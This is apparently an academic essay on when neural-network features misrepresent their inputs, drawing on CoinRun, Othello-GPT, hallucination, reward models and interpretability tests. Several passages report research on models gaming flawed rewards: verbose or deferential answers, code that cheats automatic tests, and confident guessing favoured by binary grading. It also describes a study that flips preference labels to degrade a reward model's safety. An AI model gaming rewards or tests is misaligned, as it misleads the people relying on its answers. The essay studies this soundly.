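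The researchers call these hallucinations, which treats them as errors. The way the network uses the buzzsaw feature supports this reading. The researchers edited the network's weights to make it blind to the feature and tested it on 10,000 levels. The share of levels lost to buzzsaws rose from 0.37 to 12.76 per cent, while losses to enemies did not rise. The later layers therefore used the feature to avoid buzzsaws, so on a consumer-based theory it misrepresented the crouching agent. The network also had other ways to detect buzzsaws, since the unedited agent lost 32.20 per cent of levels to them when they were invisible.

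The edits did not include the coin feature, so it is less clear what that feature did for the agent. If the actor ignored it, switching it on never changed an action or the reward, so its reward-relative content is empty. It could still have content through the critic, which is trained to lower a separate loss for bad estimates. But then the feature's activation on the yellow-brown shape counts as correct if the agent went on to finish the level, even though there was no coin. Leaving aside a small discount for delay, the activation brought the estimate closer to the outcome by raising it from 95 to 98 per cent. The definition can miss ordinary errors if situations are defined broadly, and count lucky accidents as successes if they are defined narrowly.

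Langosco and colleagues define what an agent pursues by its behaviour, asking whether its path looks more like that of something heading for a goal or that of a device with fixed reactions. In their test on simulated paths across a grid, a path to the place where the goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed, compared with 0.0674 for a path that mostly wandered at random. Because this method needs no information about internal states, an agent can, by this definition, pursue the wrong thing while its features represent coins, walls and enemies correctly.

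### False sentences and next-word prediction

Petersen's doubt about language models was that a false sentence may not be an error in predicting the next word. A model does well by predicting a misconception that its training text often repeats. But Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models would produce falsehoods even if every sentence in the training text were true. Such falsehoods are failures of prediction. For example, a model that has learned nothing about someone's birthday might give each of 365 dates the same probability. Its loss on the true date would then be about 5.9, compared with near zero for a model that had learned the date.

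The argument compares producing sentences with judging them. One can turn a model into a judge by counting a sentence as valid whenever the model gives it more than a certain probability. Suppose half the sentences in a test are valid and half are random errors. If the possible errors far outnumber the valid answers and the model's probabilities are well calibrated, the model produces errors at least about twice as often as it misjudges the test sentences. Birthdays follow no pattern, so a model that has not learned them can't judge them well and will produce wrong ones. If 20 per cent of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, one should expect the model to get at least 20 per cent of birthdays wrong.

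Features inside the model may also be judged by a different standard from its output. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, models that play the board game Othello build internal representations of the board to work out what comes next. If a feature for a black disc is active when the square holds a white one, it misrepresents the board, even if the final prediction is good. *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (2024) adds that anyone who calls a model a next-token predictor rather than just a number cruncher is already appealing to its function, and that the same reasoning supports describing it as more than a next-token predictor.

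*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (2026) draws a less favourable conclusion from function-based theories, arguing that features of pretrained models represent statistics about which words occur together, and that fine-tuning redirects them towards human beliefs rather than the world. Human beliefs would then have the same role as the mislabelled donkeys. If the people who rate answers share a misconception, a feature that marks statements as true will earn reward by being active on that misconception. This activation is an error if the feature represents truth, but not if it represents what people believe. Where the raters' beliefs are accurate, however, either interpretation explains the feature's success, so the training history alone does not favour the view that it represents belief.

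### Grading that rewards guessing

Reward can also diverge from truth even when no false belief is involved. Kalai and colleagues consider tests that give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right has an expected score of 0.1, while "I don't know" scores 0. Of ten popular benchmarks they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and one gave partial credit. They conclude that optimising models for such tests encourages confident falsehoods.

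They propose stating a confidence threshold *t* in each question and deducting *t*/(1 − *t*) points for a wrong answer. If *p* is the chance of being right, the expected score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

The expected score is above zero exactly when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 0.5, a wrong answer loses 1 point, so the guess with a 10 per cent chance of being right now has an expected score of 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8.

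The grading rule changes a feature's reward-relative content. Suppose a feature, like the known-entity features in Claude and Gemma, makes a model answer instead of declining. If training scores answers as right or wrong with no penalty for wrong ones, the gain from activation is *p*, the model's chance of being right, so the gain is positive whenever that chance is above zero. The feature's content is then roughly "a question worth a guess", which is correct even when the guess is false. With the penalty and a threshold of 0.5, the gain is 2*p* − 1, and the content becomes "a question the model will probably answer correctly". If the feature instead represents that the model knows the answer, it is wrong about most guesses under either rule.

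Guessing therefore meets the same condition for evidence as the donkeys did, because training can reward a model for answers it doesn't know. But we still lack evidence about features. Kalai and colleagues prove that guessing is the best policy under such grading and document how common the grading is, but they don't show that it shaped any particular internal state. They also reproduce OpenAI's results for GPT-4, whose confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched its accuracy before reinforcement learning, and note that models may lose this match afterwards. These results fit their argument, but they concern the model's outputs rather than its features.

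### Features tied to reward in language models

A feature whose content is fixed by reward is different from a feature that is about reward. The CoinRun critic's estimate is about future reward and can be false by being too high. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, looked for states about reward in language models. They trained a small network to predict from a model's internal state whether its answer would be correct, and found that less than 1 per cent of the neurons, which they call value neurons, were enough for the prediction.

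Xu and colleagues then set the top 1 per cent of value neurons in one early layer to zero. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems fell from 75.2 to 37.0 per cent, whereas it was 77.0 per cent when they zeroed the same number of random neurons. Accuracy changed much less on two tests of factual recall, from 42.6 to 46.2 per cent on one and from 27.2 to 24.2 per cent on the other. They call this evidence preliminary, partly because the neurons they chose may overlap with those that have large activations. The reward in these tasks was also 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, so the neurons could equally well represent that an answer will earn reward or that it will be correct.

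Reward models offer a closer parallel to the donkeys. A reward model learns from human preferences to score answers, and those scores are then used to train a language model. In *SAFER*, Shi, Xie and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on about 102,000 pairs of answers and used a sparse autoencoder to find 32 features related to safety. They used these features to find the pairs that most strongly favoured safe answers, reversed the preference in a small share of them, and trained new reward models. The new models scored much worse on safety and about the same on ordinary conversation.

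This shows that a few wrong labels can change what a reward model favours, but not that they change what its features represent. A feature for harmful requests might respond to the same text as before, while changes in later weights alter its effect on the reward. *SparseRM* (2025), for example, predicts preferences by weighting features that already exist in a language model, so the preferences determine how much each feature counts but do not create the features. On a test of truthfulness, four of the ten most important features concerned whether statements are correct, including one for "WRONG, untrue remarks".

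Models that exploit a flawed reward provide evidence on the other side. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes how models come to favour traits, such as wordiness and deferential formatting, that go with high scores but do not make an answer better. A feature that promotes long answers because raters liked them is accurate if it represents what earns reward, but inaccurate if it represents quality. However, some internal states seem to distinguish cases that the reward does not. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) derived a direction for "shortcut" from 60 pairs of contrasting sentences unrelated to programming, and the direction sorted all 20 held-out pairs correctly. A program that cheats to pass an automatic test earns the same reward as one that passes legitimately, so reward alone can't supply the content of a feature that is active only for the cheating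 program. Sorting sentences correctly does not yet prove that the direction works this way when a model cheats, since it might track talk about shortcuts.

### Explaining why reward was earned

A deeper problem with reward-relative content is that it doesn't explain success. Artiga's *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* states the rule that consumer-based theories rely on: a signal's content is whatever the least detailed explanation of its consumer's success has to mention. For the beaver's splash, that is danger. If the splash instead represented "diving now will succeed", the explanation would be that diving succeeded because it would succeed. Similarly, we don't explain why answering "horse" lowered the loss by saying that the feature correctly represented that it would.

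A defender could reply that the label is in the file before the network answers, so it explains without circularity why the answer "horse" lowered the loss. The label also covers all 518 successful activations, on 490 horses and 28 donkeys, with less detail than "horse or donkey". Artiga's rule is to choose the least detailed explanation, so it seems to support "labelled 'horse'".

This reply keeps the explanation but gives up the definition, because a label is a fact about the world, not a gain in reward. Millikan's point about infected flies also applies here. A picture carries information about its label only through what it shows, so the network can be sensitive to labels only by being sensitive to animals. And when the trained network sorts new pictures, there are no labels for the feature to be right or wrong about. The reply is more convincing for a language model trained on human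 ratings, because text carries plenty of information about what people approve of. The content "people will like this answer" can explain why an answer earned reward, and it remains true or false after training ends, but it is still an ordinary content about people.

### States that describe and direct

Reward-relative content may seem attractive because it combines a description of the situation with guidance about what to do. Millikan's pushmi-pullyu representations have both descriptive and directive content. The descriptive content depends on the consumer's success, as before, and the directive content is the effect the signal has the function of producing. When a hen finds food, for example, her call describes where the food is and directs her chicks to go there and eat.

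On this account, the horse feature in the simple classifier describes the picture as showing a horse and instructs the network to answer "horse". When the picture shows a cow at night, the description is false, but the network still follows the instruction. The state that made the CoinRun agent run right may have been mainly an instruction to move right, which the agent followed even after it had passed the coin. If so, the agent failed because following the instruction no longer earned reward, and it could have failed this way without any feature misrepresenting the level.

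Artiga objects that these rules make every representation a pushmi-pullyu. In outline, the argument is:

1. On consumer-based theories, a state is a representation only if it passes from a producer to a consumer.
2. The consumer has the function of producing some effect in response, and the producer has the function of helping it to do so.
3. The representation is therefore meant to make the consumer produce that effect.
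4. On Millikan's rule, the representation directs that effect.
5. So every representation that describes something also directs something.

Artiga thinks defenders of these theories should not accept this result, but leaves open whether they should drop the double content or revise the theory. For networks, the result would mean that directive content hardly distinguishes one feature from another, because every feature that training shaped affects some later layer. A feature for edges, for example, would also be an instruction to that layer to raise certain activations.

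One could reserve directive content for features that push towards acting regardless of what the rest of the network has detected. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering* (2026) reports a possible example. The researchers compared a model's activations when it was exploiting its reward with those when it chose to submit a failing solution instead. The component common to both had a cosine similarity of 0.63 with the direction in which activations move during an ordinary reasoning turn, and the researchers relate it to an "approach to action" feature. Because this component occurs before opposite decisions, it is unlikely to describe either one.

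The direction that separates exploiting from declining also mixes two behaviours. Pushing the model's activations towards the declining end makes the model more likely to reject the exploit, but also more likely to stop working and submit what it has. Labelling this direction "reward hacking" would therefore leave out its effect on when the model stops.

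## What experiments could tell an erring feature from one with a broader content?

Researchers changed a model's activations, watched what it did, and learned that the "reward hacking" direction also affects when the model stops working. Similar experiments could help decide whether a horse feature misrepresents a cow at night, but we first have to specify which results would count as a mistake. Harding's *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* gives criteria for this in language models.

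### Measuring whether a state is wrong

Harding takes three conditions on representation that philosophers widely endorse and applies them to a network's activations on a task:

- Information: the activations carry information about a property of the input.
- Use: the network uses this information to perform the task.
- Misrepresentation: an activation could, at least in principle, misrepresent the property.

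She tests each condition with probes, which predict a property of the input from the network's activations.

The activations carry information about horses if a probe predicts "horse" well on pictures outside its training set. Subtracting the probe's average loss from the initial uncertainty gives a lower limit on the amount of information. In the invented set of 1,000 pictures that included ten cows at night, half the pictures show horses, so the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. A probe that gives "horse" a probability of 0.96 when the feature is active and 0.02 when it is inactive has an average loss of about 0.18 bits, so the feature carries at least 0.82 bits about horses. By the same calculation, it carries about 0.85 bits about "horse or cow at night", so both contents pass this test.

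To test whether a network uses information about a property, researchers change its activations so that probes predict that property with less confidence, while probes for other properties give the same results as before. If the network's output then gets worse in the expected way, it was using the information. Suppose a language model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99 per cent probability and "are" at 1 per cent. If removing information about singular and plural makes the two words equally likely, the model was using that information. If the model instead gives "was" 99 per cent and "were" 1 per cent, the intervention has disturbed something else.

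To test for misrepresentation, researchers push the activation towards the correct value and see whether the output improves. Harding imagines that BERT judges the sentence "John danced waltzes across the room" ungrammatical because it takes "waltzes" for a verb. If that is the explanation, changing the activation until probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to accept the sentence.

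The result depends on which property the researcher chooses. If it is "horse", the activation on the cow at night needs correcting, and correcting it may fix the answer, but if it is "horse or cow at night", the activation is already correct. Harding acknowledges that her criteria do little to determine which of several contents a state has. She adds that it may be indeterminate which of two properties the network represents if researchers can't change the information about one without changing the information about the other. This could easily be true of "horse" and "large plain outline".

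A probe should also read the activations only in ways that later layers could. *Use and usability* illustrates this with people who see faces in electrical outlets. Suppose faces and outlets cause different patterns of activity in a brain area, but only a complicated decoder could separate them. If later areas can read only simple differences, they will sometimes respond to an outlet as they would to a face. One can call this a misrepresentation even though the activity contained enough information to distinguish the two.

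Harding also identifies two problems with a common shortcut, replacing the activation on one input with the activation on another that differs in one property. For the cow at night, researchers might substitute the activation from a picture of the same cow by day. This assumes that the feature represents the cow correctly by day. The substitution also shows how the network behaves when it represents the animal as it would in daylight, which may differ from how it would behave if it represented the night picture correctly.

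### Whether representation requires the possibility of error

Yetman (2025) drops Harding's third criterion in *Representation in large language models*. Yetman holds that a state represents something if it carries information about that thing, the system can exploit the information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the thing, and the state helps cause that behaviour. These conditions are jointly sufficient, and none of them involves error.

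Harding wants misrepresentation to explain failure, just as correct representation explains success. Yetman objects that accurate representations can lead to failure and inaccurate ones to success. Someone who holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will reliably get lost. A driver who uses only the highways will do as well with a map that is wrong about everything except the highways as with a perfect map. Yetman concludes that representation and misrepresentation explain nothing by themselves, so a test for representation doesn't need to mention misrepresentation.

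The best reply is that Harding's criterion requires only that a state could be wrong, not that its errors always cause failure. The highway map meets it because the map is wrong about the side streets. Yetman's description of the map even relies on a standard of correctness independent of the driver's success.

But the example is a reason not to treat Harding's experimental test as a definition. Correcting the side streets would not improve a trip along the highways, so the test would not reveal a misrepresentation on that trip. Harding says that incorrect representations usually make performance worse, but not always. So an improvement after correction is evidence of an error, but if performance doesn't improve, the error may just have been harmless on that occasion.

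Dropping Harding's third criterion makes little difference to the horse feature. The content "horse or cow at night" seems to meet all of Yetman's conditions, since the network reliably answers "horse" for most horses and most cows at night, and the feature helps cause this. It also meets Harding's third criterion, because the feature would misrepresent a plain-coated cow by day. The criterion rules out only contents that can never be false, such as "whatever activates this feature". *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts it on the grounds that a state must be able to misrepresent in order to represent, but this doesn't settle when a state actually misrepresents.

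*Readout Representation* (2025) defines misrepresentation as a difference between the signal that a chosen method extracts from a feature and the true signal. By this definition, the feature misrepresents the cow at night if the method extracts "horse", but not if it extracts "horse or cow at night". The definition is clear enough to use in an experiment, but by choosing the method, the researcher has already decided whether the feature is in error or has a broader content.

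### A circuit with a wrong value

In a simple enough system, there is little doubt about what an internal state stands for. Geiger, Harding and Icard describe such a system in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, a circuit that receives a pair of shapes and a pair of faces. One internal variable encodes whether the shapes are the same, and another encodes whether the faces have the same expression. The output is "yes" when the two variables agree, so it should be "yes" if both pairs match or if neither does.

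Suppose the input is two identical shapes and two smiling faces, so the correct output is "yes". An experimenter can force a variable to the wrong value.

| Intervention | Shapes the same? | Faces the same? | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Face variable set to 0 | Yes | No | No |
| Both variables set to 0 | No | No | Yes |

Setting the face variable to 0 makes it misrepresent the faces, and the output is wrong as a result. Setting both variables to 0 produces two misrepresentations that cancel out, so a correct output doesn't show that the internal states were correct.

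This case is easy because the circuit's designers have said what each variable is for, and because the experimenter caused the error by overriding the circuit's normal operation. The cow at night is more like the other example, in which a network matches a simple circuit on all but one pair of inputs and matches a more complicated circuit perfectly. The network misrepresented that pair only if we are justified in preferring the simple circuit even though it fits less well.

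Geiger, Harding and Icard suggest several reasons for preferring the simple circuit. If a larger system treats the network's response as an error and tends to correct it, the simple circuit describes what the network is moving towards. The simple circuit may also better predict what the network will do with new inputs or after more training, which matters because researchers see only a small sample of its behaviour. For example, if a child has learned the general method for shapes and faces, we would expect them to manage shapes and arrows as well. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite an experiment by Huang and colleagues in which finding the internal variables of a model's method helped to predict how the model would handle variations on a task, such as a price in Turkish lira instead of dollars.

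The appeal to correction is strong for a network that is still learning, but weak for one whose weights are frozen. The appeal to prediction depends on what the exceptions are like. If a network errs on only one pair in 10,000, the complicated circuit adds a detail that will hardly ever matter. But the horse feature responded to eight of the ten cows at night, so it will probably activate on the next one, as "horse or cow at night" predicts and "horse" does not.

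The description "represents horses but often errs in the dark" predicts the same activations as one that gives the feature a broader content, so predicting activations gives no reason to choose between them. The two descriptions can differ only in what else they lead us to expect, such as what the later layers do with the activation or how learning changes it.

### Matching any network to any algorithm

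To compare a network with a circuit, researchers also have to decide which internal states correspond to the circuit's variables. Networks usually spread a variable over many neurons, so researchers recode a layer's activations as a new set of numbers, change some of those numbers, and convert the result back into activations. In a network trained to compare two pairs, groups of neurons did not match the circuit without recoding, but rotating the activations was enough to reveal a match.

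Sutter, Minder and colleagues prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) that this method shows nothing if researchers may use any reversible recoding, however complicated. Any network then matches any algorithm that gives the same outputs, under fairly weak assumptions. Roughly, the network must be large enough to fit the algorithm, and its layers must keep different inputs distinct.

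Their experiments suggest that this happens in practice. They used a task in which a language model has to work out which of two people in a sentence receives something. With a flexible enough recoding, language models with random weights matched an algorithm for this task on every intervention tested, even though they can't do the task. In models with more training, a simpler recoding was enough for a perfect match.

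The theorem makes it harder to say where an error occurred. Consider two algorithms that both answer "horse" to a cow at night:

1. A horse detector responds to the cow, and the output follows the detector.
2. A horse detector correctly stays silent, but a separate check for dark, plain shapes overrides it.

The detector is wrong in the first algorithm and right in the second, but both algorithms give the same outputs. If any recoding is allowed, a large enough network matches both, so matching the first can't show that the network contains a mistaken detector. The error and broad-content readings are even harder to separate. "Horse, with errors at night" and "horse, or cow at night" can be two names for one variable with the same causes and effects, in which case no recoding could support one name over the other.

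One remedy is to allow only linear recodings, such as rotations. This is reasonable if later layers read information linearly, but it assumes that networks store information linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that some small networks store sequences in a way that no linear recoding captures, though they know of no such case for a causal variable in a pretrained large language model. They accept that a network implements every algorithm that some recoding matches to it, but say that not every such match explains what the network does.

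Untrained networks can also serve as controls. On function-based theories, a network with random weights misrepresents nothing because its features have not been selected for any function. If a method finds a "horse" variable equally well before and after training, it has not found anything that training produced.

### What the later layers expect

Suppose the horse feature in the earlier video network activates on a dark shape walking towards a lamp. Researchers can examine what the network predicts will appear in the light. Suppose also that in its training videos, as in the invented pictures, 45 of the 53 dark animals that activated the feature were horses and the other eight were cows. If the network gives a mane a probability of about 0.85 and horns about 0.15, the later layers treat the activation as a sign that the animal is probably a horse but may be a cow. If it gives a mane a probability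 of 0.99, they treat the animal as a horse.

On most theories, the hedged prediction supports a broad content, because the later layers have adjusted to what activates the feature at night. The confident one supports the view that the feature is in error on consumer-based theories and on Shea's, since such predictions succeed only when a horse is there. Neander's theory would still allow that the feature correctly represents an outline and that the later layers infer too much from it. For Buckner, it would matter whether the failed prediction leads the network to correct itself.

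Researchers would also have to switch the feature off and check whether the network stops predicting a horse, since another feature might cause that prediction. The test also needs a network that makes several predictions. A classifier that only outputs "horse" or "cow" doesn't show what else it would predict about the animal, so its later layers can't reveal much about the feature's content.

### Correcting a position in Othello

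A network that plays Othello provides the clearest example of changing an internal state to see whether behaviour changes too. Othello players take turns placing discs on a board and turn over any of the opponent's discs that they trap between their own. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) describes Othello-GPT, a language model trained on written lists of moves without being given a board or the rules. According to Yetman, up to 99.99 per cent of the moves it predicted were legal. When the training games left out a quarter of the possible lines of play, 99.98 per cent were still legal, so the model had not simply memorised games.

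Probes could recover the board position from the model's activations. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) describes how the researchers then changed the activations to reflect a different position, and the model's predicted moves changed too. This meets Harding's condition of use. A successful probe alone would not have been enough. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeded even on a one-layer version of the model.

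Later work shows that a wrong label can look like an error in the network. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that the model represents each disc as belonging to the player whose turn it is or to the opponent, rather than as black or white. Suppose a researcher had labelled a feature "black disc here" when it really represents "my disc here". The feature would be active on black discs when black is to move and on white discs when white is to move, so it would seem to be wrong every other turn. These apparent errors disappear once the label is corrected. A pattern in a feature's apparent mistakes is therefore a reason to check whether the feature represents something else before concluding that it misrepresents its input.

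These interventions show that the model uses its internal board, but they don't show that it ever misrepresents the board on its own. To test that, researchers could start with an illegal move that the model predicts without any interference. At an error rate of 0.01 per cent, a million predictions would include about 100 such moves. If the internal board shows the wrong owner for a disc, researchers could correct it and see whether the model then predicts a legal move.

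If it does, the feature misrepresented the disc according to consumer-based theories and Shea's, because legal moves depend on who owns which discs. Neander's theory could support the same conclusion more easily than in the case of the cow. A cow can look like a horse, but in Othello the moves so far fully determine the position, so there is no misleading appearance for the feature to represent instead. But if the feature follows a rough rule, such as responding to a common series of moves that usually leaves a disc on a certain square, Neander could say that it correctly represents that series. Under Buckner's theory, the correction alone would not show whether the feature misrepresented the disc, because the researchers made the correction, not the model.

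If correcting the feature does not stop the model from predicting an illegal move, the feature may still have misrepresented the board. The same study of Othello-GPT found hints that the model has several ways of predicting legal moves near the end of a game, so another mechanism might keep producing the illegal move. Harding warns of the same problem for early layers, where back-up mechanisms may cancel the effect of an intervention.

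A successful correction isn't conclusive either, because it may work even when the feature was right. For example, switching off the grass feature in the earlier cow classifier would fix its answer for an empty meadow even if the feature was correct about the grass. Researchers can distinguish these cases by looking at the feature's other uses. If the network also has to name the place in the picture, a feature that is wrong about grass should make it worse at recognising a meadow. If correcting the activation improves every answer that depends on the feature, it is much more plausible that the feature was wrong.

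### Looking for a penalty in the training data

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a network's present behaviour. For a single feature, researchers would want to know whether its activity on cows at night raised or lowered the loss. If the developers saved copies of the weights during training, researchers can run those copies on the training examples and use the chain rule to calculate the effect.

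Researchers need the result for each example, because a total over all the night pictures would hide the eight harmful activations on cows among the 45 helpful ones on horses. They also need the result for the feature itself, because a wrong answer raises the whole network's loss, and training may then have corrected mainly other features.

Evidence that training penalised the response to cows supports the view that the activation is an error on consumer-based theories, since it shows that this response was not part of what made the network succeed. The penalty also makes the activation an error if content is reward-relative. On Neander's theory the activation need not be an error, because training may have favoured the response to outlines overall even though it was penalised on a few cows. For Buckner, the penalty in a classifier isn't evidence that the network corrects its own mistakes,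 because it comes from labels that people supplied.

If attribution shows that the response lowered the loss, as with the donkeys that people had labelled "horse", consumer-based theories and reward-relative content both support a broader content. If the training data contained no cows at night, attribution finds neither a penalty nor a benefit for responding to them, so the test adds no evidence.

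### Whether further training removes the response

On Buckner's theory, a state's content depends on how learning would correct it, so one experiment is to train the network further. Suppose the video network keeps learning from its failed predictions, and its horse feature gradually stops responding to cows at night. Buckner would conclude that the earlier responses were errors. On theories that base content on past training, the feature's content was fixed before this further training, so the result is only indirect evidence about what the original training favoured. Neander could say that the feature at first represented outlines, and did so correctly, but now represents something narrower.

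The extra training has to resemble the original. With suitable data and labels, engineers can remove almost any response, including a correct one. Fine-tuning the animal classifier for a veterinary practice, for example, would strengthen the response to cows, but that wouldn't show that the feature had represented "horse or cow" all along. Training on new examples with the same objective gives better evidence than training on a new task. But if the response persists, this may only mean that nothing in the pictures distinguishes the two animals in the dark.

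Researchers should also look at where the network changes. The misuse reading becomes more plausible if the feature keeps responding to cows but the later layers rely on it less, as in the experiments that retrained only the last layer. On Buckner's theory, the error reading gains support if the feature stops responding to cows while the later layers use it as before. Often both the feature and its use will change, and it may then be unclear whether the feature researchers find afterwards is the one they started with.

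### Obstacles and a missing experiment

Attribution is often impossible for outsiders because the developers of many leading language models don't publish their training data or the intermediate copies of their weights. Further training also requires access to the weights, and a fair test may require many runs, since networks trained from different random starting points can solve the same problem differently. Those runs take little computing for a small image classifier but a great deal for a large language model. Researchers can use small models such as Pythia, whose developers have released both the training data and the intermediate weights, but the results may not carry over to larger models.

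The feature may also depend on the method used to find it. A sparse autoencoder with more features may split a "horse" feature into one for horses by day and another for large animals at night. The activation on the cow would then look like an error in the original feature but a correct response in the "large animals at night" feature. A linear probe might find a third direction that does not activate on the cow. The later layers may use none of these directions exactly, so researchers would first have to show that the direction they are testing has the effects they attribute to it.

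An obvious way to check the tests would be to run them on small networks that contain detectors with known imperfections. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have done this to separate misrepresentation from broad content. The small networks that Stevinson and colleagues used to study interference come close, but those experiments mainly concerned output categories rather than detectors inside the network.

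Such a study could give a network a noisy signal that a horse is present and penalize misses much more than false alarms. Suppose the penalty is 9 points for a miss and 1 for a false alarm. If the probability of a horse is *p*, the average penalty is 1 − *p* for responding and 9*p* for staying silent, so responding is better whenever *p* is above 0.1. When the signal indicates a probability of 0.2, a well-trained detector will therefore respond even though it will be wrong four times out of five. The designers could make the network combine this detector with other information before it answers, and sometimes reveal the animal afterwards so that the network can learn from its mistake.

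The experimenters would then know how often the detector should respond without a horse, and could see which tests identify those responses as false alarms. This would help show whether the tests reliably reveal how a network uses a detector. It would not settle the dispute between the theories, because a supporter of Neander could say that the detector represents the noisy signal and represented it correctly every time.
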